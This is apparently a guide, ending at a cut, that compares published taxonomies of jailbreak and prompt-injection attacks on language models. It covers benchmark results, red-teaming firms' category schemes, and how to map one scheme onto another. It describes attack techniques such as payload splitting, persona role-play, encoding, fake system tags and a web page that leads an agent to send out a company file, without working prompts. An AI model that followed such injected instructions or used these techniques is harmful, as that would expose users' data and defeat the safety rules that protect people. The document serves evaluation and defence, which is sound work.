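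The rule also depends on information that a prompt may not contain. Maple and colleagues want labels to follow from a prompt's observable features, yet they separate plain edits from reusable ones partly by how the attacker produced them. A person and an automated search could produce the same rewording, and someone who has only the text would then have to guess its category.

*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), a system for turning published attacks into runnable code, avoids this problem by giving each attack two labels. "Search" records how the attacker found the prompt, and "carrier" records how the prompt disguises the harmful request. The encoded prompt from an automated search fitted two groups in version 0.5, but here it gets a clear value for each label.

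### What version 0.7 leaves out

The taxonomy excludes prompts with no dominant technique. For practical reasons, it also excludes multi-turn attacks, indirect prompt injection, tampering with training, weaknesses in surrounding software, and deception aimed mainly at people. In a multi-turn attack, the attacker reacts to the model's answers, so testers find it harder to repeat the attack exactly or give it one label. An indirect injection involves documents, tools and content of uncertain origin as well as the prompt.

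These exclusions can change which model looks safer. Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested 15 models with both single messages and longer conversations. The attack success rate for Gemini 3 Pro rose from 18.10% with single messages to 73.35% in conversations, and the rate for GPT-5.4 rose from 2.74% to 24.68%. For Nova Lite, it fell by 34.74 percentage points. Because the rate rose for some models and fell for another, a reader cannot estimate a model's conversation score by adding a fixed amount to its single-message score.

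The position of translated attacks is less clear. Maple and colleagues' sixth requirement includes translation among the methods a taxonomy should cover, but their stated scope excludes multilingual and cross-lingual attacks. Version 0.5 included cross-language attacks. A model that complies with harmful requests when users translate them could therefore do better on a test that follows the new scope, even if the model hasn't changed.

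A company whose agent reads web pages would also need a test of indirect injection, such as AgentDojo.

### The case against sorting by outcome

Many security frameworks sort attacks by what they lead to, such as a data leak or a broken policy. Maple and colleagues accept that this suits risk registers, audits and conversations with managers. But they object that harm and method are independent, so knowing the harm doesn't tell you which method caused it. If a report gives 20% for "policy evasion", a developer can't tell whether to improve the handling of encodings or of role-play, and a tester can't tell which attacks to include next time.

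NIST's taxonomy, OWASP's lists and Cisco's framework are classed as schemes organised around risk. That description fits some better than others, since NIST also sorts attacks by what the attacker has access to. Still, NIST gives direct attacks a single category number, which covers most of the methods in the MLCommons tree, so the objection to risk-based schemes applies to it in practice.

The argument is convincing for choosing attacks, but a buyer also needs to know the outcomes. In the v1.0 results, attacks raised the rate of unsafe answers about violent crime from 1.56% to 16.67%, while the rate for sexual content fell from 20.31% to 17.67%. Sorting by method alone would have hidden this difference. MLCommons keeps both kinds of category, but the v1.0 paper reports results by hazard and by attack separately, without results for each combination, so a reader can't tell whether role-play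 was especially effective for violent crime.

### From a taxonomy to scores

Version 0.7 did not include comparative scores because the judges' accuracy varied across attacks. Maple and colleagues said a later benchmark should have reproducible results, a defensible choice of attacks, code that others can audit, broad coverage, and a check on the judge for each family of attack.

Version 1.0 followed in October 2026, using the same taxonomy to test eight models with openly downloadable weights. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% on plain prompts to 18.65% under attack, a resilience gap of 7.57 points. The gap in version 0.5 was 19.8 points, but Maple and colleagues warn against reading the drop as progress, because the models, prompts, attacks and judge had all changed.

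How the harmful requests were selected also affects the scores. Maple and colleagues ran about 12,000 candidate prompts on 12 systems and kept those that at least two systems had answered unsafely. They then favoured the prompts that most systems had handled safely, since an attack can only make a difference when the system would otherwise refuse. Reviewers picked 24 short, direct requests from these for each of 11 hazards. This is a sensible way to choose requests for testing attacks, but the resulting rates don't describe harmful requests in general.

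Coverage of the taxonomy is still partial. MLCommons used 12 attacks, with at least one from each of the eight categories. It then dropped the only attack in one category, which relied on harmless-looking framing, because the judge could not assess it properly. The published scores therefore cover seven of the eight categories. Each attack belongs to one leaf, so the remaining 11 can represent at most 11 of the 17 leaves.

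The testers tried several configurations of each attack on three development models and kept the ones that succeeded most often. The 35.7% for role-play and templates therefore describes strong examples of that category, and a random sample of role-play prompts might succeed less often. The low figure for encodings may partly come from models that failed to decode the request and gave a harmless answer without recognising any danger. A more capable successor might decode the same prompt and comply.

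MLCommons also withheld each model's results by attack category because it couldn't yet give margins of error for them. That is a reasonable precaution with a judge that flagged 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe. But buyers still can't use the benchmark to find out which kinds of attack a particular model resists, and providing that information was one of the main reasons for building the taxonomy.

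### Three academic schemes

Academic researchers have produced many other ways of sorting attacks. *SoK* (2026), which introduces a scheme named PIAtlas, compares 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and sets of labels. Three recent schemes differ from the MLCommons tree in instructive ways: the one by Hong and colleagues, the one from Sapienza, and the one that Wang (2026), in *AttackEval*, built for testing filters. All of them cover an attack known as payload splitting, in which the attacker breaks a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to put together, but they classify it differently:

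| Scheme | Sorts by | Labels per attack | Where payload splitting goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLCommons v0.7 | What the attacker does to one prompt | One | Composition and ordering; out of scope if the pieces come in separate messages |
| Hong and colleagues | The attacker's access, then the method | All that apply | Prompt modification |
| Giarrusso and colleagues | The mechanism that gets past the safeguards | All that apply | Cognitive overload |
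| Wang | How the attack evades a defence | One | Contextual attacks |

Hong and colleagues first published their scheme in October 2025, and the current revision covers 272 studies. The scheme first sorts attacks by the attacker's access to the model. A "black-box" attacker can only use the model's public interface, while a "white-box" attacker can see or change its internals. The next level covers methods such as modifying the prompt, searching automatically for one that works, using another language model to write it, and spreading the attack over several turns.

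Classifying attacks by the attacker's access to the model helps a reader judge who could carry them out, but it can put identical prompts in different categories. Suppose two attackers find the same string of characters that breaks a model's refusals, one by using the model's internal gradients and the other by only sending queries. Hong and colleagues would class the first attack as white-box optimisation and the second as black-box optimisation, whereas MLCommons has a single category for such strings.

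Hong and colleagues give an attack every label that fits, because they think a single dominant label would hide combinations. They also tested 20 attacks on 11 models and found that removing a single method could reverse the order of two categories. Any ranking of categories could be this sensitive, including the one in the MLCommons results, where a category may contain only one or two attacks.

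The Sapienza scheme comes from a class exercise. In two-hour sessions, 48 master's students attacked Minerva-7B, a small Italian and English model, mostly in Italian. Their nine tasks included getting biased or harmful text, making the model hallucinate, and extracting a secret word. Giarrusso and colleagues combined earlier taxonomies with what they saw the students do, and arrived at seven families: impersonation and fiction, privilege escalation, persuasion, cognitive overload, encoding and obfuscation, conflicting goals, and data poisoning. According to the *Guarding the Guardrails* project page, these families contain 50 techniques.

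The term "data poisoning" could mislead someone comparing reports because its meaning varies. In most security writing, including NIST's and MLCommons', it means tampering with the data a model learns from. Giarrusso and colleagues use it for manipulating the conversation, for instance by starting with innocent requests and gradually making them more harmful. A buyer who saw their 17.2% success rate for data poisoning, the highest of the seven attack families, might check the vendor's training data even though the attacks were made through the conversation.

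Multiple labels also affect how to read the success rates. Attacks succeeded in 185 of the 1,364 conversations, but the successes for the seven families add up to 311, because a successful conversation that used three families counts once for each. The 15.1% success rate for impersonation therefore includes attacks that may have succeeded for another reason. Combinations of techniques could matter a great deal. One pair succeeded in 6 of 20 conversations (30%), compared with 13.6% overall, although 20 is a small sample.

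Labelling is also difficult. Giarrusso and colleagues gave GPT-5 a set of conversations in which attacks had succeeded, without the target model's last reply, and asked it to identify the techniques. On average it found 22% of the technique families that human annotators had marked, and 26% when its instructions included the taxonomy. Newer models may do better, but an evaluator who relies on automatic labels should report how well they agree with human ones.

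AttackEval has ten categories of attack in three groups. Syntactic attacks change the form of the text, contextual attacks exploit how a model follows a conversation, and semantic or social attacks use emotion, flattery, threats or fiction. Wang wrote 25 prompts for each category and tested them on a simulated email assistant with progressively stronger filters.

Similar role-play attacks can fall into different groups. Wang classifies a prompt that gives the model a new persona as a syntactic attack and one that sets up a fictional world as a social attack, while Giarrusso and colleagues put both in one family. Wang's syntactic group also contains both the most and the least successful categories against the strongest filter, obfuscation at 76% and persona prompts at 12%. The group's average success rate is 32%, but it would be 17% without obfuscation.

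AttackEval counts an attack as a success if the prompt gets past the filter, whatever the model would have answered. With no filter, every category would score 100%. Wang calculated the headline figure of 97.6% for combining obfuscation with emotional manipulation from the two separate rates, rather than measuring it. The formula assumes that the attacks work independently, then adds a bonus for how well they complement each other. Without the bonus, it gives about 87%.

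These definitions explain an apparent contradiction between the benchmarks. Obfuscation is the strongest category in AttackEval, but it is the weakest of Sapienza's seven families, at 9.4%, and one of the weaker categories in MLCommons v1.0. Persona prompts rank last in AttackEval, while role-play and templates rank first in MLCommons. An encoded request can get past a filter that can't decode it, then fail because the model can't decode it either. A persona prompt is easy for a filter to recognise but can work well on a model without a filter. AttackEval's ranking is therefore more useful to a buyer choosing a filter, and MLCommons' is more useful to one choosing a model that will run without one.

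## Reading a red-teaming firm's categories

A red-teaming firm usually tests one customer's product, with the customer's instructions, tools and filters in place. Its report typically names the system, lists attack categories with a result for each, and links the findings to standards such as OWASP's lists. The customer may have influenced all of this. With Promptfoo's testing tool, for example, the customer chooses the target, the tests and the attack methods, and can choose which standards the report mentions.

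Many firms publish the taxonomies behind their categories, and these often reflect the firms' products.

### How products influence the categories

CrowdStrike, a security company, sells software that monitors prompts and responses while an AI application runs. Its *What is prompt injection?* sorts attacks into four classes, each with its own methods of detection and defence. For example, one class covers disguised instructions, which CrowdStrike suggests detecting by converting all text to a standard form before scanning it. These classes are convenient for someone setting up a filter.

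A firm that protects agents has more reason to sort attacks by what the attacker gains, because preventing file theft requires different controls from preventing a huge computing bill. Palo Alto Networks, another security company, uses four categories based on impact in its guidance on applications and agents. HiddenLayer, which sells runtime protection and red-teaming, sorts attacks by method and goal. In *Updating HiddenLayer's APE Taxonomy*, Lu (2026) explains that a successful attack used to mean that the model said something bad, but it may now mean that a system changed a record or took an unauthorised action.

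Firms also compete on the size of their lists. CrowdStrike and Cisco each describe their taxonomy as the most comprehensive of its kind. A long list gives testers more ideas, but it doesn't show that they tried every entry on a particular customer's system.

### Separate labels for method and goal

HiddenLayer calls its scheme the Adversarial Prompt Engineering (APE) taxonomy. In *Introducing a Taxonomy of Adversarial Prompt Engineering*, Parker, Simpson and Lu (2025) describe attack methods at three levels. A prompt is the exact text of an attack, a technique is a pattern found in many prompts, and a tactic is a group of techniques that work in similar ways. For instance, faking an earlier conversation and faking a tool's output are two techniques within the tactic "Context Manipulation".

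The attacker's objective has a separate label. Testers can see the method in the prompt, but they usually have to infer the goal. HiddenLayer's first list of objectives didn't fully respect this separation, since it included evading filters, which is normally a step toward something else. Lu's update replaced that list with objectives under three kinds of impact:

- Confidentiality covers nine objectives, including exposing the system prompt, leaking users' data and copying the model.
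- Integrity covers another nine, such as redirecting a task, using tools without authorisation and producing prohibited content.
- Availability covers four, including slowing the service down and "denial of wallet", which means running up the owner's bill.

The full names of these impacts include three of the attacker goals in NIST's taxonomy, but the categories cover different things. HiddenLayer puts prohibited content under integrity, whereas NIST has a separate category for misuse. A jailbreak that produces a phishing email would therefore be misuse in a report that follows NIST and an integrity violation in one that follows HiddenLayer, and this difference alone could make the reports' "integrity" percentages differ.

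In the 2026 update, HiddenLayer also added three techniques, removed four and demoted three more to subtypes or examples. It renamed "Templating", in which the attacker supplies wording for the model's answer, to "Response Priming". A customer comparing reports from before and after June 2026 should treat the two names as the same technique, and shouldn't confuse "Templating" with the MLCommons category for role-play and templates.

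Lasso Security makes a similar distinction between technique and intent. Saban's *A Standardization Guide to Prompt Injection* lists nine families of text-based technique: overriding instructions, role-play, false context, formatting tricks, switching languages, social engineering, encoding, splitting up the harmful request, and "instruction smuggling" (hiding instructions in content the model has to process). It concentrates on two intents, jailbreaking and extracting the system prompt.

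Under this scheme, a "jailbreak" figure would cover every technique used to get around the safety rules, so adding Lasso's jailbreak count to its role-play count would count some attacks twice. MITRE, by contrast, lists jailbreaking as a technique.

Lasso's two intents don't cover the earlier example of a supplier's web page that makes an agent send out a company file. The technique is instruction smuggling, but the attacker wants the file, which is neither prohibited content nor the system prompt. Saban mentions manipulating agents as a possible goal but doesn't give it a category.

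Saban also defines prompt injection as a malicious intent combined with a technique, which seems to exclude a plain request for something forbidden, but Parker and colleagues accept that a malicious prompt may use no special technique. Modern models usually refuse blunt requests, as Saban notes, so a firm that includes many such requests will tend to report a lower success rate than one that leaves them out.

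CrowdStrike's detailed taxonomy uses codes beginning with IM for how an instruction reaches the model and codes beginning with PT for how the attacker phrases it. A document that contains a false claim of authority gets one code of each kind. Neither code records what the attacker gained, so a customer also needs to know the outcome.

CrowdStrike (2026) added IM0018 for users who unknowingly bring an attacker's text into a system, for example by saving a customer's note that an assistant later reads. The category is a good fit for an employee who pastes in a supplier's email without noticing the hidden instruction, a case that is hard to classify under OWASP's and NIST's definitions.

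CrowdStrike's four broad classes (overt, indirect, social or cognitive, and evasive) are less precise than its codes. "Indirect" describes the route of an attack, while the others describe its wording, so an encoded instruction in a web page is both indirect and evasive. The taxonomy has also grown quickly, so a claim to have covered all of it should include a date. CrowdStrike's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* mentions over 150 techniques, and the current edition of its *Taxonomy of Prompt Injection Methods* mentions more than 220.

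### Whether HiddenLayer's scheme fits under OWASP and MITRE

Parker and colleagues wrote that HiddenLayer's taxonomy could go into OWASP's and MITRE's frameworks as "a sub-tree underneath their prompt injection categories". Customers could then convert reports easily, because every HiddenLayer finding would also count as prompt injection under the other two frameworks. In *About the APE Taxonomy*, HiddenLayer makes the weaker claim that its taxonomy "complements" those frameworks.

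The original claim holds fairly well for HiddenLayer's techniques and OWASP's list. OWASP's entry LLM01 includes jailbreaks, so it can cover techniques aimed at a model's safety rules as well as those that take over an application. "Indirect Visibility" may be an exception. It manipulates what a search system retrieves or how it ranks the results, so it may also belong under OWASP's entry on vectors and embeddings.

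MITRE's catalogue classifies the same attacks differently. HiddenLayer lists obfuscation as one of its tactics, but MITRE lists *LLM Prompt Obfuscation* (AML.T0068) as a technique separate from prompt injection (AML.T0051). Jailbreaking also has its own number. MITRE then divides prompt injection by how it arrives or what triggers it, whereas most of HiddenLayer's techniques could arrive by any route, so the same HiddenLayer branch would have to appear under several of MITRE's divisions.

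The objectives fit worst. Most of them correspond to other entries in OWASP's list, or to ATLAS tactics:

| HiddenLayer branch | Under OWASP's LLM01? | Under MITRE's AML.T0051? |
|---|---|---|
| Context Manipulation | Yes | Partly; some uses are jailbreaks, AML.T0054 |
| Obfuscation | Yes | No; AML.T0068 is separate |
| Confidentiality objectives | No; mainly information disclosure and exposure of hidden context | No; closest to the exfiltration tactic |
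| Integrity objectives | Mostly no; they include excessive agency, misinformation and unsafe handling of output | No; closest to the impact tactic |
| Availability objectives | No; mainly unbounded consumption | No; closest to the impact tactic |

Some objectives don't require prompt injection. An attacker could run up a bill with a flood of ordinary requests, or copy a model by collecting its answers. Cisco's taxonomy lists both separately from prompt injection.

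Parker and colleagues made the claim when the objectives were still a short list outside the main hierarchy. A customer can reasonably convert most of HiddenLayer's technique labels to LLM01, but has to check each technique to convert them to ATLAS. The objectives need a separate mapping for either framework.

### Cisco's objectives

The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* classifies attacks first by the attacker's objective. It lists 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. Direct and indirect prompt injection are techniques under "Goal Hijacking", while jailbreaking is a separate objective. Another objective contains 25 kinds of harmful content, so Cisco's scheme includes a hazard taxonomy as well as an attack taxonomy.

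Several of the objectives are really methods. Few attackers jailbreak a model or impersonate a user for its own sake, and Lu's criticism of HiddenLayer's old list applies to these entries too. The numbering also assigns each technique to one objective, although Cisco acknowledges that many techniques serve several. "Detection Evasion", for example, is listed under supply chain compromise, but Cisco says it can help with nearly every other objective. A customer who looks only at the prompt injection results could miss Detection Evasion.

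A customer who wants a total for disguised attacks has a similar problem, because obfuscation appears under direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking, and again in an objective that also covers impersonation. They would need the results for each subtechnique and to know whether the firm had counted any attack under more than one.

Even the category numbers can be ambiguous. In Cisco's December 2025 report, AITech-1.3 is "Multi-Agent Prompt Injection" in the main text and "Goal Manipulation" in the appendix. OB-005 is "System Manipulation" in one place and "Persistence" in another. A firm using this scheme should therefore give each category's name and number, and the date of its copy of the taxonomy. Cisco keeps a current version online, and says in its *Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework* that it maps the taxonomy to NIST's attack taxonomy, MITRE ATLAS and both OWASP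 lists.

Cisco recommends testing whether different jailbreak methods can produce each kind of harmful content, which would give a customer results for every combination of hazard and attack.

### Promptfoo's catalogue of tests

Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins* lists 157 plugins, each testing for a particular problem. They come in six categories: brand, compliance and legal, datasets, security and access control, trust and safety, and custom tests. A second list, *Red Team Strategies*, covers ways of delivering the tests. For example, a plugin might generate a harmful request, and a jailbreak strategy would then try variations to get it past the filters.

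In this system, most plugins cover types of failure, and strategies are the methods an attacker uses to cause them. Promptfoo warns that strategies can raise the attack success rate considerably. If a report gives results only by plugin, the customer can't tell whether the AI system failed on a plain request or only after a determined jailbreak attempt.

Some plugins are in unexpected categories. Excessive agency, which OWASP treats as a security risk, is under brand. The plugin that checks whether a system recognises dangerous drug combinations is under security and access control, while one about extracting documents from a search system is under compliance and legal. A "security" score could therefore get worse when an assistant gives an honest user poor advice about combining drugs, but not when it lets someone steal a document.

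Promptfoo's terminology also varies. Its article on jailbreaks and prompt injections distinguishes the two, but its plugin list describes HarmBench's harmful behaviours as a test of prompt injection. A customer has to look at the individual plugins to know what a "prompt injection" total includes.

Promptfoo also offers ready-made sets of tests for several standards, but their names can be misleading. The "NIST" set refers to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide to managing risk, not to the attack taxonomy with NISTAML numbers. The MITRE set is arranged by tactics such as discovery and exfiltration, so it doesn't directly give a result for AML.T0051. Another set is for ISO/IEC 42001, which has no attack categories. A good result on any of these sets means that the system passed tests Promptfoo considers relevant to the standard.

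The choice of tests also depends on the product. Promptfoo advises customers not to run security and access control tests on a bare foundation model, and says injection attacks don't apply to a simple prompt-and-response design. Skipping irrelevant tests saves time, but an assistant with fewer features may get a better total than one with more because it was tested on fewer kinds of attack.

Who owns the tool may matter when a customer uses it to choose between models. Kim reports in *Promptfoo* that OpenAI acquired the company in March 2026, and OpenAI's *Red teaming* guide recommends Promptfoo to developers. This isn't evidence that the tests are biased, but a customer comparing OpenAI's models with a rival's would benefit from getting results from a second firm.

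The five schemes compare as follows:

| Firm | Main categories | Published examples | Standards it refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenLayer | Tactics and techniques, with objectives under three impacts | Sample prompts | OWASP's LLM list, MITRE ATLAS |
| Lasso | Nine technique families and two intents | Sample prompts | OWASP's LLM and agentic lists |
| CrowdStrike | Four classes, with codes for delivery and wording | Sample prompts for some techniques | OWASP's LLM list, NIST's risk framework |
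| Cisco | 19 attacker objectives | Descriptions and scenarios | NIST's attack taxonomy, MITRE ATLAS, both OWASP lists |
| Promptfoo | Six groups of plugins, with separate strategies | Some tests use public datasets | OWASP, MITRE ATLAS, NIST's risk framework, ISO/IEC 42001, EU AI Act |

These taxonomies don't include how many attacks were tried in each category or how many worked. Those counts are specific to each test, so the customer has to find them in the firm's report or ask for them.

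### Why firms withhold their prompts

Firms keep test prompts private for several reasons. HiddenLayer's *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets* (2025) says the firm doesn't want to help attackers by publishing truly dangerous data. It also warns that developers of defences train on known attacks, which inflates their scores on public tests. Cisco leaves exact procedures out of its taxonomy because they are too numerous and change too quickly to catalogue.

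HiddenLayer also has a commercial reason to keep its collection of effective attacks private. The collection is part of what customers pay for when they buy its datasets, red-teaming and consulting, and a competitor could copy it at little cost if it were published.

The concern about training is a strong argument for keeping a current test set private, but a firm could release prompts after it stops using them. The argument about misuse is stronger for some prompts than for others. An attack that works on a product already in use could do immediate harm, but many techniques are already well known. Saban publishes examples for all nine families, and HiddenLayer itself says attackers of average skill already have many effective tools.

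None of this is a good reason to withhold a successful attack from the customer whose system it broke, because the customer needs it to reproduce the failure and check the fix.

Secrecy can also hide a poor test. HiddenLayer reviewed public datasets and found one with 602,000 rows and no labels, in which many prompts were designed only to make a model print a set phrase. Another had 662 rows and consisted mainly of prompts meant to provoke politically biased statements. A firm could use either dataset and report a success rate for "prompt injection", and a customer who saw only the percentage wouldn't know that it had little to do with stolen data or hijacked agents.

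HiddenLayer sells a competing service, so it has an interest in criticising free datasets. But the datasets are public, so anyone can check its descriptions of them. Its attempt to measure their quality is less conclusive. It sent samples to three models, which refused prompts from the largest dataset less often than malicious prompts from better datasets. HiddenLayer took this as a sign that the prompts were weak. But as it points out, the most dangerous attacks also get few refusals, because the model complies.

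A firm can keep its current prompts private and still disclose how many are in each category, whether it wrote them or took them from a public source, and examples with the dangerous details removed. It can also publish a cryptographic hash of the test file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If two reports give the same hash, the customer knows, without seeing the file, that both assistants were tested with it.

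### What to ask a firm

Suppose a report gives an attack success rate of 5% for indirect injection. If the firm made 20 independent attempts, one succeeded, and the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.1% to 25%. If it made 2,000, 100 succeeded, and the interval is roughly 4% to 6%. Only the larger test could support a close comparison between two assistants.

When a report gives only category names and percentages, a customer should ask:

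1. How many goals and how many attempts were there in each category, and how many succeeded?
2. Which edition of the taxonomy did you use, and could one attack count in several categories?
3. Can we see a successful and an unsuccessful attack from each category, edited if necessary?
4. Where did the prompts come from, how old are they, and could the product's developers have trained on them?
5. What counted as a success, who or what judged it, and how did you treat partial successes?
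6. How many tries did the attacker get at each goal, and could the attacker continue the conversation or adapt after a failure?
7. Which version of the model did you test, with which instructions, tools, permissions and filters, and on what date?
8. Which categories did you leave out, and did you or the customer decide to omit them?

A perfect score is also hard to interpret without knowing the number of tests. Promptfoo lets the customer set this number for each plugin, and one of its sample configurations uses ten. A system that failed a quarter of such tests on average would still pass all ten about 6% of the time, assuming the tests were independent. In a report that covers many plugins, a few perfect scores could easily be due to luck.

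In Cisco's tests, allowing longer conversations changed which model looked safest. If one firm used only single messages and another allowed conversations, a customer can't tell which assistant is more resistant by comparing their results for "jailbreaks".

The last question matters because customers can mistake an untested category for one with no failures. A customer who sees no failures under indirect injection may assume the firm tested for it, when the agent's browser was switched off or someone left those tests out to save money. The firm should list such categories as untested and leave them out of the total.

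If the firm won't answer, the customer can still learn from a reported failure that the attack worked on that system at least once. A low attack success rate is much harder to interpret, because the firm may have tried only a few weak attacks.

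## Mapping one scheme's categories onto another's

A buyer comparing two reports often can't match categories by name, because researchers use many names even for well-known attacks. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026), an audit by the security company Palo Alto Networks, found GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) under 29 names in 376 papers. GCG is an automated search for strings of characters that make a model stop refusing. Another attack, AutoDAN, had 11 names in 259 papers.

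Two schemes can also use the same name for different attacks, as NIST's taxonomy and the Sapienza scheme do with "data poisoning". A buyer who matched those categories by name would be comparing unrelated attacks.

It is safer to ignore the category names at first. The buyer describes the attacks in each category by a few separate properties, then uses those descriptions to decide how the categories relate.

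### Describing the attacks

Four properties account for most of the differences between schemes: how the attack arrives, what technique it uses, what it aims at, and how many turns of conversation it takes. Here are four attacks described this way:

| Attack | How it arrives | Technique | Aim | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's web page | In a page the agent reads | Plain command | Stealing a file | One |
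| Persona | Typed by the user | Role-play | Forbidden content | One |
| Gradual escalation | Typed by the user | Harmless requests leading to a harmful one | Forbidden content | Several |
| Disguised email | In a message the assistant reads | Encoding | Misusing a tool | One |

Each scheme uses only some of these columns. NIST's 2025 categories depend on the arrival and the aim, so the persona attack and the gradual escalation both fall under NISTAML.018. MITRE divides prompt injection by arrival or trigger, so the web page and the disguised email both fall under AML.T0051.001. The MLCommons tree sorts attacks by technique, but it covers only the persona attack, because the others take several turns or arrive in content that the model reads.

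A tester who has filled in the four columns can usually work out an attack's label in all three schemes, but nobody can fill in the columns from a label alone. For example, "NISTAML.018" doesn't show whether the attacker used a persona or a long conversation, so someone who has only that label can't place the attack in the MLCommons tree.

A mapping needs a column for every property that either scheme uses. For instance, Hong and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's access to the model, so a mapping to their scheme needs a column for access.

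### How PIAtlas decomposes prompt injection

Stavros Damianakis and Konstantinos Psounis of the University of Southern California based their scheme, PIAtlas, solely on "construction", which they define in *SoK*, published in October 2026, as how the attacker builds the injected text to make the model comply. They separately record delivery (including the number of turns), the attacker's goal and the method of finding the prompt.

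They arrived at their classes by holding the attacker's request fixed. Suppose an attacker wants an email assistant to send meeting notes to an outside address. The attacker can leave that request alone and still change other parts of the text to make the assistant more likely to obey. Damianakis and Psounis describe a model as making six decisions before it acts on an instruction, each based on a different part of the text, and they define one class for each part:

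| Class | What the attacker changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | Cancelling earlier instructions |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | Formatting that imitates a system message |
| Obfuscation | How easily a check can read the text | Encoding, or another language |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | A claim of authority or urgency |
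| Scenario framing | The situation | A persona or a fictional world |
| Output coercion | The form of the response | A ban on refusing |

The classes divide into 34 techniques, which divide into 131 sub-techniques. The six decisions simplify how a model behaves and do not describe its internal workings. Damianakis and Psounis call the number six a heuristic and say what would make them add or merge a class.

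PIAtlas labels pieces of text within an attack, so one attack can have several labels. For example, one AgentDojo template poses as a message from the user and sits inside a tag that presents it as a notice to the model. The pretence is social engineering, the tag is structural spoofing, and the command in the message is instruction manipulation. MLCommons allows only one category per prompt, so a tester following its rule would have to choose the dominant technique or leave the prompt out.

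Written rules settle the borderline cases. A false claim to be the system's administrator is structural spoofing if the attacker uses a fake system tag, and social engineering if the attacker makes the claim in ordinary prose. Giving the model a persona is scenario framing, but a person claiming a role is social engineering. Annotators decode any hidden text first because they must be able to read the instruction before applying the other tests. They check for instruction manipulation last and give that label to any text that fits no other class.

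Damianakis and Psounis also mapped 1,488 categories from 44 other schemes onto their own and found that 779 corresponded to at least one of their classes. The other 709, almost half, described something other than technique, such as a goal or a delivery route. Mapping can't add the missing information, so a count of attacks labelled "data theft" can't be turned into a count of encoded attacks.

None of the 1,488 categories needed a seventh class, which Damianakis and Psounis present as evidence that six are enough. This evidence is somewhat weak because they also decided which categories belonged to their classes and which described some other property.

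Recording an attack's delivery separately from its class is useful in practice. Damianakis and Psounis examined 13 publicly disclosed incidents from 2024 to 2026 and found that none used more than three classes and that many relied on a delivery trick, such as hiding an instruction in a web page's comments. A report that gave only the class would describe many of these attacks as plain commands and omit why they worked.

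PIAtlas covers only attacks that override instructions from someone the system trusts more than the attacker. This excludes a jailbreak sent to a bare chatbot, even if it uses the same persona or encoding as an attack that PIAtlas covers. A buyer can still use PIAtlas's class names to describe the jailbreak's techniques, but should not count it as a PIAtlas injection.

### Five relationships between categories

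Once the attacks have descriptions, the buyer can compare the categories. Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) set out a method for this in NIST IR 8477, *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*. They wrote it for cybersecurity and privacy documents but say it should work for any type of information.

First, the person making the mapping writes down who will use it and why, which kinds of item it covers, which direction it runs and how complete it will be. A buyer might write, "We need to know which results in report A come from attacks that report B also tested." The purpose affects which links are worth including. A security team looking for further reading could use links from OWASP's prompt injection entry to every MITRE technique that mentions injection, but most of those links would be useless to the buyer.

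The second step is to choose how to express the relationships. NIST uses "concept crosswalk" for the simplest option, a list of items that are related in some unspecified way. That is enough for finding further reading, but a buyer comparing percentages needs to know how the items are related. Scarfone and colleagues offer a more precise style based on set theory, with five possible relationships: "subset of" (narrower), "superset of" (broader), "equal", "intersects with" (overlapping) and "no relationship".

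Applied by meaning to categories from schemes already described, they give results like these:

| First category | Second category | The first is | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenLayer's "Templating", before June 2026 | HiddenLayer's "Response Priming" | Equal | HiddenLayer renamed the technique |
| MLCommons v0.7, role-play and templates | OWASP LLM01:2025 | Narrower | OWASP counts every jailbreak as prompt injection |
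| OWASP LLM01:2025, direct | NISTAML.018, 2025 edition | Broader | OWASP includes accidental injections |
| NISTAML.018, 2025 edition | MITRE AML.T0054 | Overlapping | Both include typed jailbreaks; NIST's also covers hijacked applications, and MITRE's seems to include jailbreaks carried by documents |
| Sapienza's "data poisoning" | NIST's "data poisoning" | Unrelated | One concerns conversations, the other training data |

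Scarfone and colleagues also ask for the basis of each comparison, which can be wording, meaning or the result of putting the two items into practice. They give the example of two nearly identical requirements, one about "users" and the other about "individuals", which only overlap in wording but may be equal in meaning. In the table above, the two kinds of data poisoning are equal in wording but unrelated in meaning. Attack categories should normally be compared by meaning, and a crosswalk based on names should be labelled as such.

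The relationship determines what a buyer can do with the numbers:

- **Equal.** The buyer can compare the two results directly, provided the evaluators also scored the attacks in the same way.
- **Narrower or broader.** Counts convert in one direction only. Every successful role-play attack in an MLCommons test is also a success under LLM01:2025, but an LLM01 total doesn't show how many successes came from role-play. Rates don't convert in either direction. A 36% success rate for role-play isn't a 36% success rate for prompt injection.
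- **Overlapping.** The buyer needs to know which attacks fall in the shared part. Scarfone and colleagues point out that "intersects with" records the existence of an overlap but not its nature, so software can't convert it automatically into a more informative relationship.
- **Unrelated.** The results concern different attacks and shouldn't appear side by side under one heading.

Buyers can also go wrong by linking two schemes through a third. Suppose one firm maps its persona tests to OWASP's LLM01:2025 and another maps its poisoned web page tests to the same category. Both mappings are correct, since each firm's category is narrower than OWASP's, but the two firms may not have run any attacks of the same kind. When two firms' tests share an OWASP label, the buyer still has to compare the firms' own categories with each other.

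The last step is to work through the pairs. Scarfone and colleagues recommend starting with a sample and having other specialists review it, because one person's assumptions can affect the whole mapping. They also advise giving a reason for each relationship and checking the pairs in both directions. NIST's glossary entry *Relationship* defines a relationship as the comparison that the mapping's developer "asserts", which describes a crosswalk well. If a vendor supplies a crosswalk, the buyer should check the reasons before relying on it.

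A spreadsheet is enough for a single comparison. For crosswalks that several organisations will reuse, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has an experimental machine-readable format. Each record has an identifier, a source entry, a relationship and space for remarks. The target entry is optional, which would allow a record for a category with no counterpart. The record should also include the edition of each scheme, since OWASP's category numbers change between editions.

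### When one category has many counterparts

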